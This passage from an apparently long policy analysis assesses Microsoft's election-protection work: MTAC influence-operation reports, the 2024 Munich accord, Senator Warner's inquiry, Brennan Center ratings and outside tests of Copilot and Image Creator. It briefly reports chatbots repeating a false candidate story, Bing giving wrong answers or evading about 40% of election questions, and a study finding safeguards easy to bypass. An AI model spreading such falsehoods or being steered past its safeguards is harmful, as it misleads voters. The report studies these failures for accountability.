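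In its reply to Senator Warner, Microsoft listed MTAC briefings on current threats among its services for election officials, but did not say how many it had held or who attended. MTAC's link to campaigns was less direct. MTAC said in its first report that its findings would "inform" the programmes of Democracy Forward, the Microsoft team responsible for protecting candidates and elections. Those findings would have been useful in Microsoft's training for campaigns, but the company has not shown which warnings were used in the sessions or led to changes in them.

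Microsoft's direct warnings to hacking victims are easier to connect to a result. Smith said the company told the adviser and the campaign about the Iranian email in June, and in August helped other people linked to a candidate secure their accounts. He credited these warnings to Microsoft as a whole rather than to MTAC, which he described as a team of "dozens" within a much larger security staff.

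The argument for publishing findings on foreign influence is that exposure weakens an operation. In *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, Masterson (2023) argued that governments and companies had limited the effect of Russian propaganda around the 2022 invasion of Ukraine by revealing it and Russia's plans. He also said MTAC was using AI to help its analysts find media and messengers backed by foreign states.

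MTAC's later reports give mixed evidence for Masterson's argument. Some accounts belonging to the Chinese short-video group disappeared from social media after public reports about them. But Iran's fake news sites were each still publishing about eight articles a week in October, two months after MTAC exposed them. The Russian operation Doppelganger moved its sites to new addresses within days of the US government seizing the old ones.

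Publicising foreign disinformation can also amplify it. Before Smith's Senate hearing, Tech Policy Press' *Senate Intel Hearing Key Questions on Election Protection* suggested asking companies how they would warn the public quickly without doing so. MTAC acknowledged the problem in September by advising journalists and officials not to exaggerate the threat from Russian "hacktivists", whose attacks are often simple but can still make news.

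MTAC did not run the signing tools or the support services for campaigns, and it did not audit Microsoft's AI products. Its five election reports did not name the software used to make any of the AI fakes, so readers can't tell whether foreign groups made any of the fakes with Microsoft's tools. The Brennan Center had asked companies to disclose this kind of misuse.

### What US agencies later supported

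The best support for MTAC's work concerns Iran. MTAC's report was dated 9 August, and the next day the Trump campaign said that Iranians had stolen and distributed its internal documents. Microsoft described the US government's response in its October report. On 18 September the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said Iranian hackers had sent stolen Trump campaign material to the media and to people then associated with Biden's campaign. On 27 September the Justice Department indicted three members of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber operation.

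These actions support MTAC's finding that Iran was targeting a presidential campaign, but not necessarily its account of how Iran did so. GZERO Media's *How Iran is messing with the US election* noted that the hack seemed to match the email in MTAC's report. Smith later testified that Microsoft's products had blocked that email. The hackers may have taken the documents from the adviser's account or another one, but Microsoft did not say which in its public reports or testimony.

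On Russia, MTAC attributed the hit-and-run video to Storm-1516 on 17 September. According to Microsoft, ODNI confirmed later that month that Russian influence actors had staged the video. The State Department offered a reward for information about people behind Rybar and cited its "TEXASvsUSA" accounts, which MTAC had described in August. MTAC published first in both cases, so it was not simply repeating the government. The agencies may have relied partly on MTAC's work, in which case their agreement would count for less.

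MTAC said Justice Department disclosures on 4 September had confirmed links it had already observed between the Doppelganger operation, the Russian president's office and an organisation called ANO Dialog. In April it had reported that the most prolific Russian groups had ties to the president's office. None of its earlier election reports mentioned Dialog, however, so readers could not use them to check whether MTAC had already known of that link.

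MTAC cited no comparable US action supporting its attributions of Chinese activity in 2024. Because Microsoft chose which government statements to mention, these cases don't show how often MTAC's attributions were correct overall.

### What readers could not check

MTAC published screenshots, some links and descriptions of how each group behaved. It withheld most of the technical evidence connecting accounts to governments. It had sound reasons for this, since hostile groups also read these reports and would learn how Microsoft finds them, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without that evidence.

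The same is true of some of MTAC's headline numbers. In April it counted at least 70 Russia-affiliated "activity sets". Microsoft's summary, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, called them 70 "actors". Neither version lists them. MTAC also said it had logged incidents of states using generative AI, but it published neither the log nor a total. Without these, readers cannot check how it compared AI fakes with simpler ones, or whether it missed successful fakes because people did not recognise them as AI.

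The reports were also incomplete. Smith told the Senate that in July a Chinese state-affiliated group had attacked an organisation supporting the US election, and that Microsoft had helped secure its systems. MTAC did not mention such an attack in its August, September or October reports.

The reports don't measure effects on voters. MTAC counted views and impressions, which include repeat viewers and people who saw a video only because someone was debunking it. When it wrote that simple methods had more "impact", it mainly meant that more people had seen the results. MTAC's general manager, Clint Watts, went further in ABC News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway US voters may escalate*. He said history had shown that deceptive content from abroad can "significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes". That may be true, but the five reports don't establish it for 2024.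 Smith was more cautious and told the Senate only that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared".

### The 2026 midterms and the federal retreat

It is unclear how much MTAC has published on elections since 2024. No MTAC report on the US midterms of November 2026 is easy to find, though other sources described foreign efforts to influence them. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) cited researchers who saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia was again the most aggressive of the three states. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) used threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to examine how tactics were changing.

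On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia and probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims. It argues that a chatbot can give a false story more credibility than any social media post. MTAC's 2024 reports concentrated on how fakes spread between people and did not consider chatbots repeating them.

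Brandt once directed ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of a federal effort that has since shrunk. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with technology companies. That August, the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to Brandt's former center. By October 2026, sources were describing weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*.

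With fewer federal staff working on foreign influence, a company like Microsoft probably has fewer government leads to compare with its own data. The public also has a harder time judging company reports. In 2024, ODNI backed MTAC's attribution of a fake video within weeks, while voters were still deciding. Such confirmation is now less likely to come before an election, if it comes at all.

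## What outside reviewers found, and what followed the accord

The Munich accord made no provision for audits, so outsiders mostly had to ask the companies what they had done. Senator Mark Warner asked in May 2024, and the Brennan Center asked again after the US election. Microsoft did well in the center's ratings, which assessed only what companies reported. The few outside tests of Microsoft's own products were less favorable, though the main ones came too early to show whether it kept its promises. The accord's commitments ran only through 2024, and no successor seems to have replaced them.

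### Senator Warner's inquiry

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, applauded the accord in February. By May he was telling reporters that he wanted the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*. On 14 May he sent the signatories nine questions and gave them ten days to answer. His letter, reproduced in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), covered provenance, public education, help for journalists, work with candidates and election officials, detection, reporting channels for victims of impersonation, and information sharing. He did not ask whether the companies had assessed their models for election risks, which was the accord's second commitment.

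Sen. Mark Warner released 19 replies from AI companies on 7 August 2024. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024) now lists 20, because ElevenLabs replied later. Microsoft's letter also covered LinkedIn and GitHub. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply.

Warner thanked the companies for "thoughtful engagement" but had four complaints. They had policies against misuse but said too little about how they enforced those policies and with what resources. They had done little sustained work with local media, civic groups and election officials. Few gave users a clear way to report impersonation. With the election less than 100 days away, he was most worried that the industry had no robust, standard way of sharing information about harmful AI content.

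The complaint about reporting channels applies less to Microsoft than to most other companies, because Microsoft had opened a page for reporting election deepfakes. It had also taken part in an Arizona exercise on deceptive AI and spoken to the National Association of Secretaries of State. But in its letter, Microsoft gave no figures for enforcement staff or removals and was evasive about information sharing.

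Warner ended his ninth question by asking, "Will your company commit to participation in a common database of violative content?" Microsoft answered by listing existing schemes in which companies exchange file hashes so that each can recognise material another has already found. These schemes deal with child sexual abuse, terrorism and intimate images shared without consent. Microsoft noted that the first two depend on clear shared definitions of material that is likely to break every member's rules. It didn't say whether it would join a database for election fakes.

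The signatories could have shared hashes of clips that met the definition of Deceptive AI Election Content they had already agreed on in Munich. Each company could then have decided what to do with the clips, which is how Microsoft said the existing schemes work. This would have addressed the reasonable objection Microsoft may have been hinting at, that companies disagree about political content and one platform may treat as satire a clip that another removes as a fake.

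Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at the Mercatus Center, criticised the replies for offering no numbers on impact. This was true of Microsoft, which described its education campaigns at length but didn't give the engagement rate Warner had asked for. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the companies were putting too much weight on provenance. His criticism also fits Microsoft, which opened its letter with Content Credentials and returned to them when Warner asked about journalists, candidates and election officials. But Microsoft didn't answer Warner's question about whether its licence terms required other companies to keep provenance signals when they built on its products.

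### How the Brennan Center rated the companies

In May 2024, Microsoft's Dave Leichtman told CyberScoop he hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the election that the companies had done a good job. The center published its assessment, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, on 13 February 2025. It praised several companies for reporting in detail, but said outsiders often had no way to verify the progress they claimed.

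The center reviewed three opportunities companies had to report: Warner's letter, the September 2024 update on the accord's website, and its own December request to all 27 signatories, which 12 answered. For each one, it rated a company on each of the eight commitments as "met", "partly met" or "not met". It marked commitments "not applicable" if they made no sense for the company's products. For example, it did not expect the chip designer Arm to have a policy on deepfakes.

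For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center read only the companies' replies and the web pages they linked to. It assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims as true, according to the paper's appendix on method. To earn a "met", a company had to describe specific actions that covered most of the examples in the accord. The center was stricter where the accord used firm wording, such as "by sharing best practices", than where it only suggested what a company might do.

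The center found that 85% of companies had given Warner some information, which matches 22 of the 26 he wrote to if GitHub and LinkedIn count as having answered through Microsoft. It also said that fewer than half had used either of the other two occasions. But its own ratings include September entries from 14 of the 27 signatories, just over half, or 12 of 25 without GitHub and LinkedIn. Companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments across the three occasions, compared with 75% in their replies to Warner.

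The full name of the "not met" rating was "Commitment not met or no information provided". The center gave it only when information was missing, not because it had found that a company had broken a commitment. Of these ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had not submitted a report on that occasion, and the other 34.5% were for commitments that a company had left out of its report.

Microsoft's subsidiaries show how much this can distort a score. Microsoft told the center that it was answering for LinkedIn and GitHub, but the center credited each company only with passages that named it. GitHub was scored as having one commitment met and seven not met, and LinkedIn as having two met, one partly met and five not met. Those scores reflect the wording of Microsoft's replies at least as much as the two companies' actions.

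### Microsoft's score

Microsoft was one of six companies that reported on all three occasions. For its final score, the Brennan Center took the best of the three ratings on each commitment:

| Commitment | Letter to Warner, May 2024 | Accord website, September 2024 | Email, January 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology against fakes | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Assessing models for election risk | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
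| Detecting fakes | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Responding to fakes | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Sharing across the industry | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Transparency | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Work with civil society and experts | Met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The final column is identical to the first, so nothing Microsoft reported after its May 2024 letter raised a rating. Its score of six met, one partly met and one not met comes entirely from that letter, which it wrote before the European Parliament, British and American elections. The January 2025 email would have earned only two "met" ratings by itself, but this doesn't mean that Microsoft had stopped doing the rest. The center already had the two earlier reports, and Matthew Masterson of Microsoft had offered the email as additional information.

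Ratings depended heavily on what a company chose to mention, as Microsoft's rating for responding to fakes shows. In May, Microsoft quoted its policy against deceptive AI election content and described its voting links on Bing, and the center marked the commitment as met. In September, Microsoft didn't discuss the policy, and the center marked the commitment as "not met". Microsoft didn't report how many fakes it had removed on either occasion.

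The center listed MTAC as part of Microsoft's evidence for transparency, but rated the company only "partly met" because it had not published reports on removals of deceptive AI election content. Such reports were possible, since TikTok said it published data on the AI-generated content it had removed. But the rating seems inconsistent with those of Meta and OpenAI, which both got full marks for transparency with threat reports as part of their evidence, even though the center's notes list no removal figures for either. OpenAI's higher rating may be justified because its threat reports covered misuse of its own models, while MTAC's election reports did not name the tools used to make the fakes.

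OpenAI and Google both finished with all eight commitments met. In its first two reports, OpenAI had also failed to describe any assessment of its models for election risk. It did so in January 2025, citing its system cards, which describe how it tests its models, and its use of outside experts who try to make the models misbehave (red-teaming). Meta got six "met" and two "partly met" ratings, one of them for assessing models, because it mentioned red-teaming but gave no examples involving election fakes. NetApp, a data storage company, got eight "not met" ratings because it submitted no report, so the ratings don't show whether it acted on the commitments.

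Microsoft might have improved its rating in the same way as OpenAI. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in May 2024, describes red-teaming of its generative AI products before release. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires Bing and LinkedIn to carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they pose to elections, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The rating is probably too harsh on Microsoft's testing but fair on its disclosure, because Microsoft doesn't seem to have published figures on how readily its models make election fakes.

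### Tests that did not rely on Microsoft's word

In late 2023, two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, published a study of Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft now calls Copilot. They had asked it about that October's elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented scandals. It avoided answering about 40% of the time. Microsoft promised to fix the reported problems, but little had changed when the researchers took another sample a month later. The company said it was still preparing its tools for the 2024 elections.

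The accord would not have covered these errors, because it excludes written text. They are more relevant to Microsoft's November 2023 promise that Bing would lead voters to reliable information. However, the researchers did most of their testing before Microsoft made that promise, so they found a serious weakness in the product but did not show whether Microsoft later kept its promise.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four image generators, including Microsoft's Image Creator, and published the results in March 2024. It gave each tool 40 prompts for misleading election images, and the tools produced them in 41% of the 160 tests. Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus refused every request for a fake picture of a candidate. The tools were much less likely to refuse pictures that could support false claims of fraud, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. This gap matters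 because such pictures can mislead people without showing anyone well known. The results came out only three weeks after the companies signed the Munich accord, too soon to judge the accord's effect.

The European Commission went further than the other reviewers by using its legal powers. In March 2024 it asked several large services, including Bing, how they were managing the risks of generative AI. Unsatisfied with Microsoft's answer, it ordered the company on 17 May to hand over internal documents and data on Copilot and Image Creator within ten days or face fines. It was concerned about false answers, the rapid spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Microsoft said it was cooperating. The Commission doesn't appear to have published what it received, so its inquiry, though probably the deepest, has added little to the public evidence.

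More recent evidence suggests that the problems persist. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, tested six popular AI models before the US midterms and found their election safeguards easy to bypass. Their result is about the industry, not Microsoft specifically. The Council on Foreign Relations described a case that autumn in which Microsoft's and Google's AI tools repeated a false story about James Talarico. This is closer to what AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found three years earlier. It is a single case and gives no error rate, but it involved Microsoft's product during an election.

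### Why a quiet 2024 does not show that the pledges worked

AI fakes apparently did less damage in 2024 than many people expected. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gave AI companies some of the credit, citing their usage policies, monitoring and links to reliable voting information. His main evidence came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, for instance, reported that fewer than 1% of conversations with its Claude chatbot touched on elections, and that only a small proportion of users seeking election information tried to break its rules.

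These reports are useful, but each company was describing its own success and could see only what people did with its own tools. Frazier did not examine Microsoft's products. He acknowledged that officials and civil society groups had accused chatbots of spreading misinformation. He wanted governments to make voluntary measures compulsory because future executives might drop them.

The evidence that AI did limited harm is stronger than the evidence that company safeguards were the reason. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that Wired magazine had collected. They found no deceptive intent in half of them. In most of the deceptive cases, they thought someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Their sample included only cases that journalists had noticed, but it did not come from the companies.

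If cheap alternatives were available, propagandists may have had little reason to use AI. This fits MTAC's finding that staged videos often outperformed AI fakes. The accord would then deserve little credit for the calm, because propagandists would probably have made the same choice without it. The companies had also introduced many of their safeguards before signing. Anyone blocked by a signatory's product could use another tool, such as Midjourney, whose maker had not signed.

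To show that the pledges worked, someone would need to know how many fakes people tried to make, how many the safeguards stopped and how many of the people who were stopped succeeded elsewhere. Microsoft has not published such figures for its own products. Its refusals and reporting page may well have stopped some fakes, but the outcome of the elections can't show whether they did.

The Brennan Center accepted that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the result of a major election, but argued that this test was too narrow because fake robocalls and chatbot errors were already eroding the information voters rely on. The argument is plausible, although the Center supported it with examples and did not measure the damage. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who runs the Center's elections programme,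 described a harm that counting changed results would miss. He said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI is part of the cause.

### No successor to the accord

The Munich Security Conference followed up on the accord by bringing signatories together with senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. In February 2025 it held a round table in Munich with 25 people from technology companies, politics, universities and civil society. Before the Munich meeting, an article on Just Security called for the conference to improve on the accord. Neither event seems to have produced an extension or a new agreement.

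The Brennan Center proposed several changes for any future accord. Signatories would follow detailed common rules on what to report, and would pay into a shared fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. Civil society groups would help write the agreement. There is no sign that the companies jointly adopted any of these changes. The audits of Bing and LinkedIn under EU law come closest, but they began independently of the accord and cover only some of Microsoft's products.

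Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that those three companies and Meta had issued new or updated election statements by June 2026. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its information since the previous election cycle. That doesn't prove it had stopped the work, but voters and officials had no new promises to hold it to.

Warner wrote again on 16 March 2026, to 17 companies including Microsoft, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). He also wrote to Midjourney and several others that had never signed the accord. In his letter to Anthropic, Warner (2026) called the voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation". This time he asked for specific measures, including better reporting processes for victims and more sharing between platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Senator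 presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. He also asked for public databases of synthetic media that broke the companies' rules, a broader version of the idea Microsoft had avoided addressing in 2024.

In October, thirteen days before the midterms, Warner said that technology companies had failed to keep their promises on deepfakes and that he had written to 25 of them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). The letters were probably the same appeal that DiMolfetta reported, in which senior Democrats asked social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content. Warner's judgement was harsher than that of the Brennan Center, which had found that many companies failed to show they had kept their promises. That is easier to establish than that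 the companies broke them.
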